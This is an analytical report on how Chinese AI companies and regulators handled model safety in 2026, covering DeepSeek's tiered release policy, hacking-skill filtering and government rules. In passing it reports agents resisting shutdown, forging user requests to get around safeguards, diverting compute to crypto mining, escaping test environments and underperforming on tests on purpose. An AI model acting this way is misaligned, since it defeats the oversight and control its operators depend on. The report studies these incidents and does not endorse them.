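In September 2026, DeepSeek gave a rare account of agents misbehaving inside a Chinese company. Agents in its production training system had tried to get answers through channels they weren't supposed to use, and some had tried to forge user requests and get around safeguards. DeepSeek tightened its access controls, The AZB reports. The problem was smaller than OpenAI's because nothing reached outside systems, but both companies responded by containing their agents better. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days while it did so, and DeepSeek isn't known to have stopped.

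Researchers developing ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, were similarly surprised when it connected to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped the activity, and there was no sign that the agent had established itself on the other machine.

These accounts show that Chinese companies let agents act in company systems before anyone can fully trust the agents. They barely cover ordinary internal use, such as how early a company's engineers start writing code with its next model, or what tests that model must pass first. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Reuters that outsiders don't know whether China has had an incident like OpenAI's, because companies might not report one. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the open internet or evaded a shutdown outside a test.

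Regulators are unlikely to reveal much more. According to SemiAnalysis, Beijing's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess models for dangerous capabilities. An unreleased model used by a company's own engineers has no outside users for these rules to protect. China's latest safety framework, published in September, warns that models may take permissions they weren't given, hide their abilities or deceive evaluators, but it sets no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability.

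Some companies may now be looking harder for faults. Alibaba, Z.ai and Xiaomi have begun setting up in-house safety evaluation teams, according to El Balad's *رويترز*. Such teams would make a company more likely to know about a fault before launch, so its release decision would reveal more about its risk tolerance. DeepSeek also has a new release policy, which the next section covers.

### Are trailing models dangerous enough to hold back?

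A Chinese developer might defend all of these releases by saying its models are too weak for the faults to matter much. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 supports this defence. On a test involving 41 recent flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing. The strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41, on average. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the deceptive Chinese agents showed the same warning signs as American ones "in less capable systems", and weren't particularly dangerous yet.

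If this is how the companies think, they might still hold back a stronger model with the same faults. An agent that disables its shutdown software in 39% of tests is a nuisance if its operator can still switch off the computer, but the same behavior would be much more serious in an agent that could copy itself across a network.

The defence works less well for misuse, because attackers compare only the models they can use. The American companies' systems are stronger, but they refuse many hacking requests, and their developers can close an abuser's account. Kimi K3 scored higher on the hacking tests than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, so Moonshot's release of K3's weights raised the level of hacking skill available to anyone without supervision. K3 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. The institutes estimated that a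 human expert would need about 20 hours, though the simulated network had no active defenders. A year earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had concluded that none of the models it tested could complete an attack from beginning to end.

The safety margin from trailing is also shrinking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the institute's warning that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities are available without the same safeguards.

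A company also can't rely on its model being too weak to be dangerous unless it has measured what the model can do. Z.ai reported coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for hacking. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4's eight-month lag shrank to about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was nearly level with the American systems that had worried their own developers, so the company had little reason to assume that V4 was too weak to need the same precautions.

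## Have Chinese developers begun to hold models back for safety?

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek set conditions that its future models must meet before it publishes their weights. In the previous six weeks, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba had each released a new flagship model after deliberately limiting its hacking ability. Chinese developers have begun to adopt safety restrictions, but those in use so far guard against misuse, and DeepSeek's strictest conditions would seldom apply to a company that trails the frontier.

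### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's document summarises its policy on what it calls systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of very capable models. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best existing ones and places it in one of three tiers. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 sets out the rules in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

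| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Nothing more: it may offer the model online and publish the weights |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Check the model against its red lines, apply strict safeguards and get explicit approval. Before publishing weights, also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release |
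| L3 | Level with or above the global frontier | Check the model against its red lines, and keep the weights private unless it can show, and has recorded internally, a sufficient safety margin |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose DeepSeek drew a line at a 5% chance that a model would help someone carry out a serious attack, and safeguards cut the chance from 8% to 4.9%. The model would be under the line but with almost no margin, so DeepSeek would probably have to keep the weights private. Real cases will be vaguer, because Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) reports that DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement.

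The Russian edition of *Inc.* (2026) reports that one risk area is enough to put a model in the top tier, even if the model trails in the other three. If DeepSeek can't show a margin, it may delay the release, publish a different version or limit particular abilities. The company's own AI ethics committee gives the approval at L2, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, and no outsider has to see the evidence.

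If DeepSeek might publish a model's weights, it must test the model without the filters used on its own website. It therefore can't reuse its defence of R1, that a separate risk-control system made up for the model's weak resistance to jailbreaks. A stricter test would also involve retraining the model to stop refusing harmful requests, as a determined attacker would. The published accounts of the policy don't mention such a test.

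TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek judges downloadable models separately from those it offers through its website and its API, which other programs use to connect to its models. A model could therefore fail the test for releasing weights and still reach millions of customers the same week. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, notes that DeepSeek has not named any model that it is withholding. DeepSeek says the policy doesn't close the weights of any existing model.

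The policy is still a large change from what DeepSeek had promised. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle and applied even to the strongest models, according to Russian accounts that АиФ collected. The company's practice may have changed less. SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek was already running such tests in private. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized the company for releasing its V3.2 model three months later without mentioning any safety tests in the accompanying document.

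### How often would the top tier apply?

DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model compares with other developers' models, so a developer that stays seven months behind the frontier would never reach L3 on general ability. In hacking, DeepSeek doesn't seem to have led even the open-weight developers in summer 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and then Moonshot's Kimi K3 were in the lead. Any DeepSeek model weaker than those two would have been in L1 for hacking, where DeepSeek may simply publish.

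Comparing models separately in each of the four risk areas gives the top tier, L3, more chances to apply. If each DeepSeek flagship had a one in ten chance of matching the frontier in each area, and the areas were independent, it would have a 34% chance of reaching L3 in at least one. But a stronger model tends to be better at everything, so the true chance would be between 10% and 34%. A company releasing two flagships a year would then face the strictest rule about once every one and a half to five years. The one in ten is a guess, and no public ranking seems to place DeepSeek in manipulation or loss of control, where tests are less developed.

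The choice of test can also change a model's level under DeepSeek's rules. In August 2026 Z.ai compared its GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm security flaws in code, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. Under DeepSeek's rules, GLM-5.3 would have been an L3 model on CyberGym and at most L2 on ExploitBench.

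Those scores, which nobody has independently verified, suggest that a trailing company could sometimes reach the top tier but could often avoid it by picking a suitable test. DeepSeek V4 had already looked much closer to the frontier on the tests its developer chose to report than on CAISI's. A company that wanted to look strong in its marketing and weak in its risk assessment would have to use different tests for each, and outsiders might notice.

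DeepSeek also needs to decide which models define the frontier. If it counts Mythos 5, it must rely on other people's scores because it can't test that model. If it counts only models on general sale, its unguarded model might fairly easily match American systems that refuse many hacking requests.

Because the tiers are relative, a model can become releasable without becoming any safer. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled that two months later. If a DeepSeek model had scored 40% and Z.ai's models were its only open-weight competition, DeepSeek would have needed its ethics committee's approval to publish the weights in early August. By September it wouldn't have, even without any progress in safety research, because Z.ai had published a stronger model.

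There is a reasonable argument for a rule based on relative ability in the three DeepSeek risk areas that concern misuse. A criminal who can already download a better hacking model gains little from a worse one, so releasing the weaker model adds little danger. The argument doesn't apply to the fourth area, loss of control. If a power company installs an agent that ignores instructions, the danger is the same whether or not somebody else's agent is more capable.

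DeepSeek also sorts models by ability rather than behavior, so a model with a serious alignment fault could face no extra conditions. For example, V4.1 Flash-1017, which often disabled its shutdown software in tests, could be in L1 for loss of control if stronger open-weight models exist.

A long American pause would make the policy's strictest tier matter much more. If the frontier stood still for seven months, DeepSeek's next flagship might catch up. The policy would then begin to restrain the company, which would need a documented margin to publish the weights.

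### Flagships with less hacking skill

DeepSeek has made rules for future models, but three of its competitors have already changed models that are on sale. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It had removed material about hacking from the model's training data and simulated practice environments, while keeping general programming skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, about a tenth lower than the 90.5% scored by a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

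K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published despite warnings from two governments. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like DeepSeek's top tier, that pledge would seldom restrict a trailing company, and it didn't stop Moonshot from planning to publish a model better at hacking than its last one.

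The safety work did not visibly slow the release either. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, 11 days after launch, the same interval as for Kimi K3.

Tencent released Hy4 on the same day, 4 November. It limited the model's security training to defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws, and left out material on building attack tools and breaking into systems. Its own specialists found no sign that Hy4 made break-ins easier and concluded that it couldn't meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments, according to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Tencent said it would publish the weights later, along with a report on its safety tests. Getting safety results before publishing the weights is an improvement on the usual Chinese practice, since few of the models in SemiAnalysis's count had a safety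 result on launch day.

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports that Alibaba filtered out data that would strengthen attacks, kept data that helps defenders, and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. At launch, the ranking site Arena placed the model first among Chinese models, and fifth overall on a preliminary count.

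Filtering is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, and a little retraining removes the refusal, whereas a model that never learned the skill has to be taught it. People with enough computing equipment can still do that teaching, and the South China Morning Post has questioned how long such limits will last once the weights are public, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). Fangcun's Li Xiaojian calls filtering a good balance between cost and effectiveness, "but it's not perfect", in Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

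### Has any Chinese model waited?

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese developer delaying a release for a stated safety reason, and the delay lasted about two weeks. When Z.ai launched the model on 14 August, it said it would withhold the weights until it had finished security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), republished from *Wired*, reports that only trusted partners had the model at first. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. It published the weights roughly when it had promised to, as IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) confirms.

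Z.ai used the two weeks before the weights came out to warn the maintainers of open-source software about flaws its systems had found. Working with Chinese security teams, it had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Only 53 of them were public at launch, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Two weeks is very little time to fix the rest, but attackers could not use the released model to exploit any flaw that volunteers had already fixed.

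Z.ai's delay was a real precaution, and a large step up from GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published without any results from hacking tests. It is weaker evidence that Z.ai would withhold a model that tested badly. Z.ai set the length of the delay in advance and announced nothing that would have stopped the release if the assessments had gone badly. OpenAI, by contrast, cancelled its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results.

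Alibaba hasn't published Qwen4-Max's weights at all, which looks like a more serious restriction. But it gave no safety reason, and it also kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private in 2025. Commercial reasons could explain this, as they seem to at Mistral. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports that Alibaba plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models, and the first came out by 4 December.

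No Chinese developer is publicly known to have delayed or withheld a model for fear that it would act against instructions. Z.ai's flagship, GLM-5.5, has had the longest known delay, which reports attribute to chips and the crackdown on distillation.

### Misuse gates and loss-of-control gates

Nearly every Chinese restriction of 2026 addresses misuse (what people might do with a model) rather than loss of control (what the model might do by itself). Examples include Z.ai's two-week wait and the data filtering at Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba.

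As with Kimi K3, a shared alignment advance would do little to persuade a developer to release weights it is withholding over concerns about misuse. It would help only if it survived retraining by a hostile user, which is much harder to achieve than teaching a model to refuse.

When a company sells access instead, better refusals are more useful, but the company still has to know who its users are. Z.ai addressed this by verifying them, which doesn't require alignment research.

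Shared alignment work would matter most for loss-of-control gates. DeepSeek's policy contains the first such gate that a major Chinese developer is known to have written down with conditions for release. A method that made agents reliably accept shutdown would lower the risk that remains after safeguards, widen the margin and perhaps allow DeepSeek to publish weights it would otherwise withhold. It could also help an L2 model get past the ethics committee. Harmful manipulation could count as either misuse or loss of control, since a swindler might order a model to deceive people, or the model might deceive its own user to finish a task.

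The advance would save DeepSeek time only if the model were at L2 or L3 in loss of control and no other area were holding it back. If the model is also at L3 in hacking, where the margin is missing because of misuse, DeepSeek still can't publish the weights. A model that ranks high in one area will often rank high in the other, since good hackers are also better at escaping from test environments. The advance would bring forward only the release of the weights, because DeepSeek could already be selling access.

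L3's strictest condition applies only to a model that has caught up with the frontier in that area, so by the time DeepSeek needs an alignment advance to meet it, DeepSeek is no longer trailing there. Americans who worry about speeding up a trailing developer have less to fear from this rule than from ordinary commercial demand for reliable agents.

Some Chinese companies have responded to loss-of-control problems with measures other than holding models back. In October Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it hadn't intended and sought information from Alibaba's map service. It denied deliberate targeting and promised tighter controls on internet access. That month the Canadian developer Cohere also reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a test file to a server in Beijing, after reasoning that it would use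 no outside tools. Other researchers blamed careless training and criticised Cohere, an Alibaba competitor, for steering the model towards the behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max three weeks later, and the precautions it advertised concerned weapons and hacking.

### Tang Jie's letter

Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu), is the most prominent Chinese executive to tie safety to growing capability. In a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, "The Giant Wave Has Arrived", he set out a two-year "Touch High" plan to pursue AGI instead of quick commercial returns. The plan has four parts: agents that carry out very long tasks, teams of agents that work without supervision, models that train themselves, and safety. On safety, Tang wrote that constraints must become firmer as capability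 grows, according to National Business Daily (2026).

He also promised resources on the scale of ten billion yuan, about $1.4 billion, for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it makes a decision. OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, a Korean commentary, adds that Tang wants to stop attaching safety measures to finished models and instead build human ethics, social norms and national law into the values a model learns. The commentary argues that nobody could remove values embedded that deeply. If Z.ai achieved this, it would ease misuse gates as well as loss-of-control gates. But it is still an ambition, and the refusals of current models are easy to remove.

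The promised resources are about six times what Z.ai's platform for selling model access earns in a year. The platform was earning 1.7 billion yuan a year as of March 2026, according to 36Kr (2026). Tang set no deadline for the spending in the reported passages. Z.ai's shares had risen about tenfold in six months, and a letter like this is partly written for investors.

Tang didn't promise to hold anything back. The same letter describes letting a system rewrite its own code inside a secure test environment, so that progress no longer depends on the speed of human engineers. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* quotes him as writing, "Anything short of the summit is failure." Tang may sincerely want safety to keep pace with capability and still have no plan for what to do if it doesn't. Z.ai's two-week wait a month later is better evidence of its risk tolerance than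 the letter, because the company gave up a little time.

### Fear or pressure?

These companies may have changed because they fear what their models can do, or because governments and customers pushed them. They did face outside pressure. On 16 October Beijing published a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and the three filtered flagships came out between 8 and 31 days later. Also in October, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. A model known for its use in crime would also make it harder for Moonshot to list its shares. The company had recently raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and might list in Hong Kong early in 2027, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches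 Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

The timing makes it less likely that Beijing's draft caused the filtering. A company can't clean its training data, train a flagship model and test it against an unfiltered version in eight days, so Moonshot must have started before the draft appeared, although it could have known what was coming. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July or Moonshot's own judgement could also have been the cause.

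Some customers want assurance that a model is safe, but many chose Chinese models because they could run them on their own machines and keep confidential data there. If DeepSeek withheld its best weights, it would lose some of these customers to competitors. DeepSeek therefore probably did not write its policy to please customers, or as an excuse to close its models and charge more. Liang had told investors in July that he saw no benefit in closed models.

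There is some direct evidence that developers fear what their models could do. Tencent's Yao Shunyu said in Hong Kong in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach "a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". The companies also gave up some performance they could have advertised. But fear of hacking and pressure from Beijing would lead to much the same filtering, and the two probably reinforced each other.

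DeepSeek's inclusion of loss of control as a risk should better distinguish these explanations, because neither Beijing's draft export ban nor the hackers who used its model gave it a reason to include that risk. In September, DeepSeek had seen its own agents forge user requests and look for ways around safeguards. But the Chinese government's safety framework warned of the same behaviour that month, so DeepSeek may have been following the official list. It also still offers V4.1 Flash despite the model's shutdown problem, which suggests that any fear it has is about models it hasn't built yet.

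## What do the Chinese government and military hold back, and why?

The Chinese government limits the AI services that companies offer to the public, and it also limits AI use in its own offices, banks and armed forces. Its binding rules on companies' services mostly concern political content and effects on users. Officials have begun to warn about agents that act against instructions, but Chinese developers don't yet have to fix this problem before launch.

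### How a chatbot gets approved

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and several ministries issued interim measures for generative AI services. Yu explains in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* that services must "uphold core socialist values" and must not produce content that subverts state authority or threatens national security. Developers must pass a security evaluation and register their algorithms with the CAC before releasing a service to the public. By early 2024 the CAC had approved 40 models and applications.

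An earlier draft would have gone further, but the final version applies the content requirements only to output that the general public can see, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. A company can therefore let its own engineers use an unapproved model. It can also publish the weights abroad. China blocks Hugging Face, yet many leading Chinese companies upload their models there, and Yu found that these copies were less censored than the versions on the companies' Chinese platforms.

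Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk in July 2026 that, under the procedure, the company runs a set of tests, submits the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China and gives officials accounts so they can try the model themselves. It has not historically had to hand over the weights. Nearly all the work concerns political and social content, and the required tests did not cover hacking.

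TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set detailed pass marks in a technical document in February 2024. Developers test their models against 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

| Test | Minimum number of questions | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers across all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
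| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so it has to discuss sensitive subjects in acceptable terms.

### Are the content rules an alignment problem?

Making a model follow these rules is alignment in the ordinary sense, because it means trying to get the model to behave as its developer intends. Developers use the same post-training methods for political answers as for other behaviour. Yu notes that DeepSeek set up a group of 20 people to write test cases on safety, including sensitive topics, and to rephrase questions so that the model would not be tricked.

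Companies also use filters, which don't depend on what the model has learned. Mind Matters (2023) describes the system the security company Qihoo 360 presented for its chatbot. Software checks the user's message and then the model's reply for sensitive words, and ends the chat if it finds any. Staff review some of the replies that get through. Qihoo 360 said it updated its word list every ten minutes, so the filter needs continual upkeep.

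The content rules clearly delayed launches in 2023. Sheehan says companies held up releases for three to six months until regulators had written the rules and worked through the first approvals. Better methods for training models to follow political instructions would have saved little of that time, because the companies were mostly waiting for officials to create an approval procedure.

Since then, Sheehan says, approval has become more like registration, though it still takes employees many hours. The size of the TC260 tests gives a rough minimum. If a person needs five minutes to judge each answer, which is a guess, 1,600 answers take about 133 hours, and four people could finish in a week. Writing the questions and retraining a model that fails would add to the total, but a company can reuse its questions for the next model. Recorded Future (2025), a security research company, judges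 that Chinese regulations probably slow down teams that want to release products to the public, but doesn't estimate by how many months.

Better training methods would save staff time and might give users better answers. Under the present procedure, they would probably bring a launch forward by a few weeks at most, and probably not at all if the company is still waiting for servers.

The more visible effect of censorship is lower-quality answers. In Yu's tests in early 2024, Alibaba's Qwen gave a fairly good answer on Hugging Face about whether China has the rule of law. On Alibaba's Chinese platform, its answer followed the official line but included nonsense such as "the rule of Frosty". Another Chinese developer, Baichuan, had a model that told Yu in Chinese that China had the rule of law and in English that it had rule by law. Yu still found the leading Chinese models close behind ChatGPT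 on questions that didn't trigger censorship. Some censorship removes the answer entirely. According to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, three Chinese chatbots gave no information when Reporters Without Borders asked them about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner who died in detention in 2017.

Chinese companies can evidently put great effort into controlling what a model says about politics, and pass the content tests, yet leave simple weaknesses elsewhere. Lingua Sinica reports that the China Media Project researchers who had got past DeepSeek's safeguards also got recipes for anthrax, fentanyl and napalm out of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with a trick that people were already using on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one such request.

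Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, may explain why. It finds that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. If so, developers largely fix what regulators choose to test. Some of this may be changing. Sheehan expects the CAC to add hacking tests to the existing procedure, and says a recent official campaign has already made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against writing malicious code.

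### The end of custom companions

In April 2026 the CAC issued rules on AI services that act like people and offer sustained emotional interaction. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* lists the main duties. A provider must warn users against excessive use and step in when it detects signs of addiction. It must not offer content that provokes extreme emotions in minors or encourages dependence that crowds out real relationships, and it may not train models on sensitive conversations.

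The largest companies removed features before the rules took effect on 15 July. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen let users build tutors, role-playing characters and companions with fixed personalities. Alibaba said it would disable Qwen's human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its broader agent functions by 15 July. ByteDance set 15 July as the date for taking Doubao's agent feature offline. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June. Users protested losing their chat histories.

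This is one of the few cases in which Chinese companies withdrew AI features on a large scale, and they did so partly because of how the models behaved. Better alignment could bring such features back sooner, because a companion that reliably noticed a user's growing dependence and responded well would make the rules much easier to obey. But providers also have to decide what counts as addiction and which conversations are too sensitive to use for training, and they cannot settle those questions with a better training method.

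The companies had commercial reasons too. ByteDance told users only that it was adjusting the product. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Dingding, a Chinese internet commentator, who thought the companies were also cutting back on features that made little money. A company with a profitable AI companion would have had more reason to adapt it.

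The April rules do not cover agents for office work. This matters for the speed-up worry because foreign rivals are much more likely to care about agents that write code or run factories than about companion chatbots.

### OpenClaw in state offices

Officials have also restricted the use of some AI agents at work. OpenClaw, a program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, lets an AI model operate a user's computer to do tasks such as clearing an inbox or checking in for a flight. It became popular in China in early 2026. In March, government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office computers, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times.

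The instructions varied, although some headlines called this a ban. Some notices barred employees from installing the program on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company network, while others required only prior approval. These details come from anonymous sources, and the ministry and state agency that Bloomberg asked did not reply. The official concern is much better documented. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines for OpenClaw and that the central bank called for caution with AI in finance.

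Under the guidelines, users should give the agent as few permissions as possible, limit its exposure to the internet and keep its activity logs on. Officials mainly feared that attackers would hijack the agent or that it would leak data. These risks are partly an alignment problem, because an agent that could reliably tell its user's instructions from an attacker's would be safer to install. One user also reported that the agent had sent hundreds of unwanted messages. But a state bank may refuse to let any foreign program read its files, even one that behaves well.

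While Beijing was issuing warnings, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for applications built on OpenClaw. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax all launched tools that worked with it. The restrictions probably delayed ministries and banks in using this particular program, but did little to slow its spread elsewhere.

### The push to deploy

Subsidies of this kind fit national policy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI+ plan, which calls for agents, smart devices and similar products to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Penetration could mean the share of people, companies or devices, so the target may be easier to meet than it sounds, but it still gives ministries and local governments a deadline. Officials have to explain a missed adoption target, but they have no comparable target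 to cite if they delay an agent because it might resist shutdown.

The government has tried to set some conditions on agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the policy calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Under the policy, users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and should keep the final say.

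A developer can meet much of this without making the model itself more trustworthy. If an agent must ask before it pays a bill, a company can add an approval button and sell the agent even if it sometimes tries to pay the wrong bill. The button slows the user down, so better alignment would still make the product more useful, but the company could launch without it.

### Framework 3.0

TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. It prepared the document under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Earlier versions appeared in 2024 and 2025.

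TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives specific warnings about loss of control, including models that refuse users' instructions or deceive testers. It cites reports of a model that altered or disabled its shutdown script to finish a task, and of models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test. It also mentions models that broke out of test environments and into real systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

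The committee also blames poor alignment directly, writing that a model can't properly absorb safety rules if its safety alignment during training is inadequate. It adds that outsiders can't easily check the safety measures in closed models, and that users can remove them from open models, after which no developer can repair every copy at once. Chinese officials therefore recognise unsolved alignment as a risk. The preface also raises the question of whether self-improving AI could advance beyond what humans can foresee and control.

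None of this requires developers to wait. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and in the same sentence makes preventing safety risks the starting point and the goal. It encourages regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision with some room for mistakes. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* adds that the framework sets out five grades of risk, and that its sandboxes come with conditions for exempting companies from liability. For agents, the framework recommends a system much like personnel management, in which each agent gets its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, a person approves its riskiest actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when the agent is no longer in use.

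Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is guidance rather than law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick. He added that companies that follow it may win more trust from customers, according to the interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Such guidance can affect behaviour, especially at companies that depend on official goodwill, but a company under commercial pressure can interpret it loosely.

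China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI told Reuters would be the first of its kind in the world. Its effect would depend on the tests and pass marks. In Fangcun's tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 allowed a shutdown 98% of the time when testers told it to, but 61% of the time when they only warned it of the shutdown. If regulators required agents to accept shutdown in 95% of trials, the same pass mark the content rules set for refusals, the model would pass the first test and fail the second.

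If regulators chose the stricter test, Chinese law would for the first time hold back the country's agents because of unsolved alignment problems, and a foreign method that made models accept shutdown could allow those agents to be released sooner. Adding a sentence to an agent's instructions would be enough to pass the lenient test.

### Which officials would put safety first?

Senior officials talk about keeping AI under control and almost never about delaying it. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said at the Shanghai conference that AI must always remain "under human control", according to ChinaTalk. In September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Beijing gives equal weight to development and security (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026), a position that can justify favoring either one when they conflict.

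Security officials sound more worried. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. That month the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned about the danger to China's critical infrastructure, but he named only American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. His concern could lead China to strengthen its defences, or just as easily to speed up its efforts to build models that match the American ones.

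Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them. Chinese officials mostly treat AI as powerful but governable, so they tend to turn to technical standards and state supervision. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

A serious accident might change these priorities, but the public might not hear of it. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, not to the public. Z.ai has taken down its public list of software flaws GLM-5.3 had found and says it will publish future findings through state databases. Beijing could therefore order a company to hold a model back after an accident, and outsiders would see only that the release was late.

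### What Chinese military writers doubt

The Chinese military would be the most worrying user of a shared alignment advance, and its decisions are the hardest to observe. Some evidence comes from what Chinese defence experts write for each other. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles published between 2020 and 2022, written by officers and researchers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defence-industry engineers, and academics.

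Many of them see AI as a rare chance to catch up with or overtake the United States militarily, but worry that the PLA is behind in developing and fielding it. They doubt that the PLA can build trustworthy AI, protect its networks and keep communications working in an intense war. Their complaints include problems with military data, a lack of advanced sensors, and weak standards and testing.

Many of the writers object to using AI that isn't trustworthy enough, contrary to some American accounts of Chinese thinking. CSET reports that they fear it could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on friendly forces. They also note that untrustworthy systems may fight less well. Even a commander who doesn't care about civilians therefore has a reason to want AI that behaves as intended.

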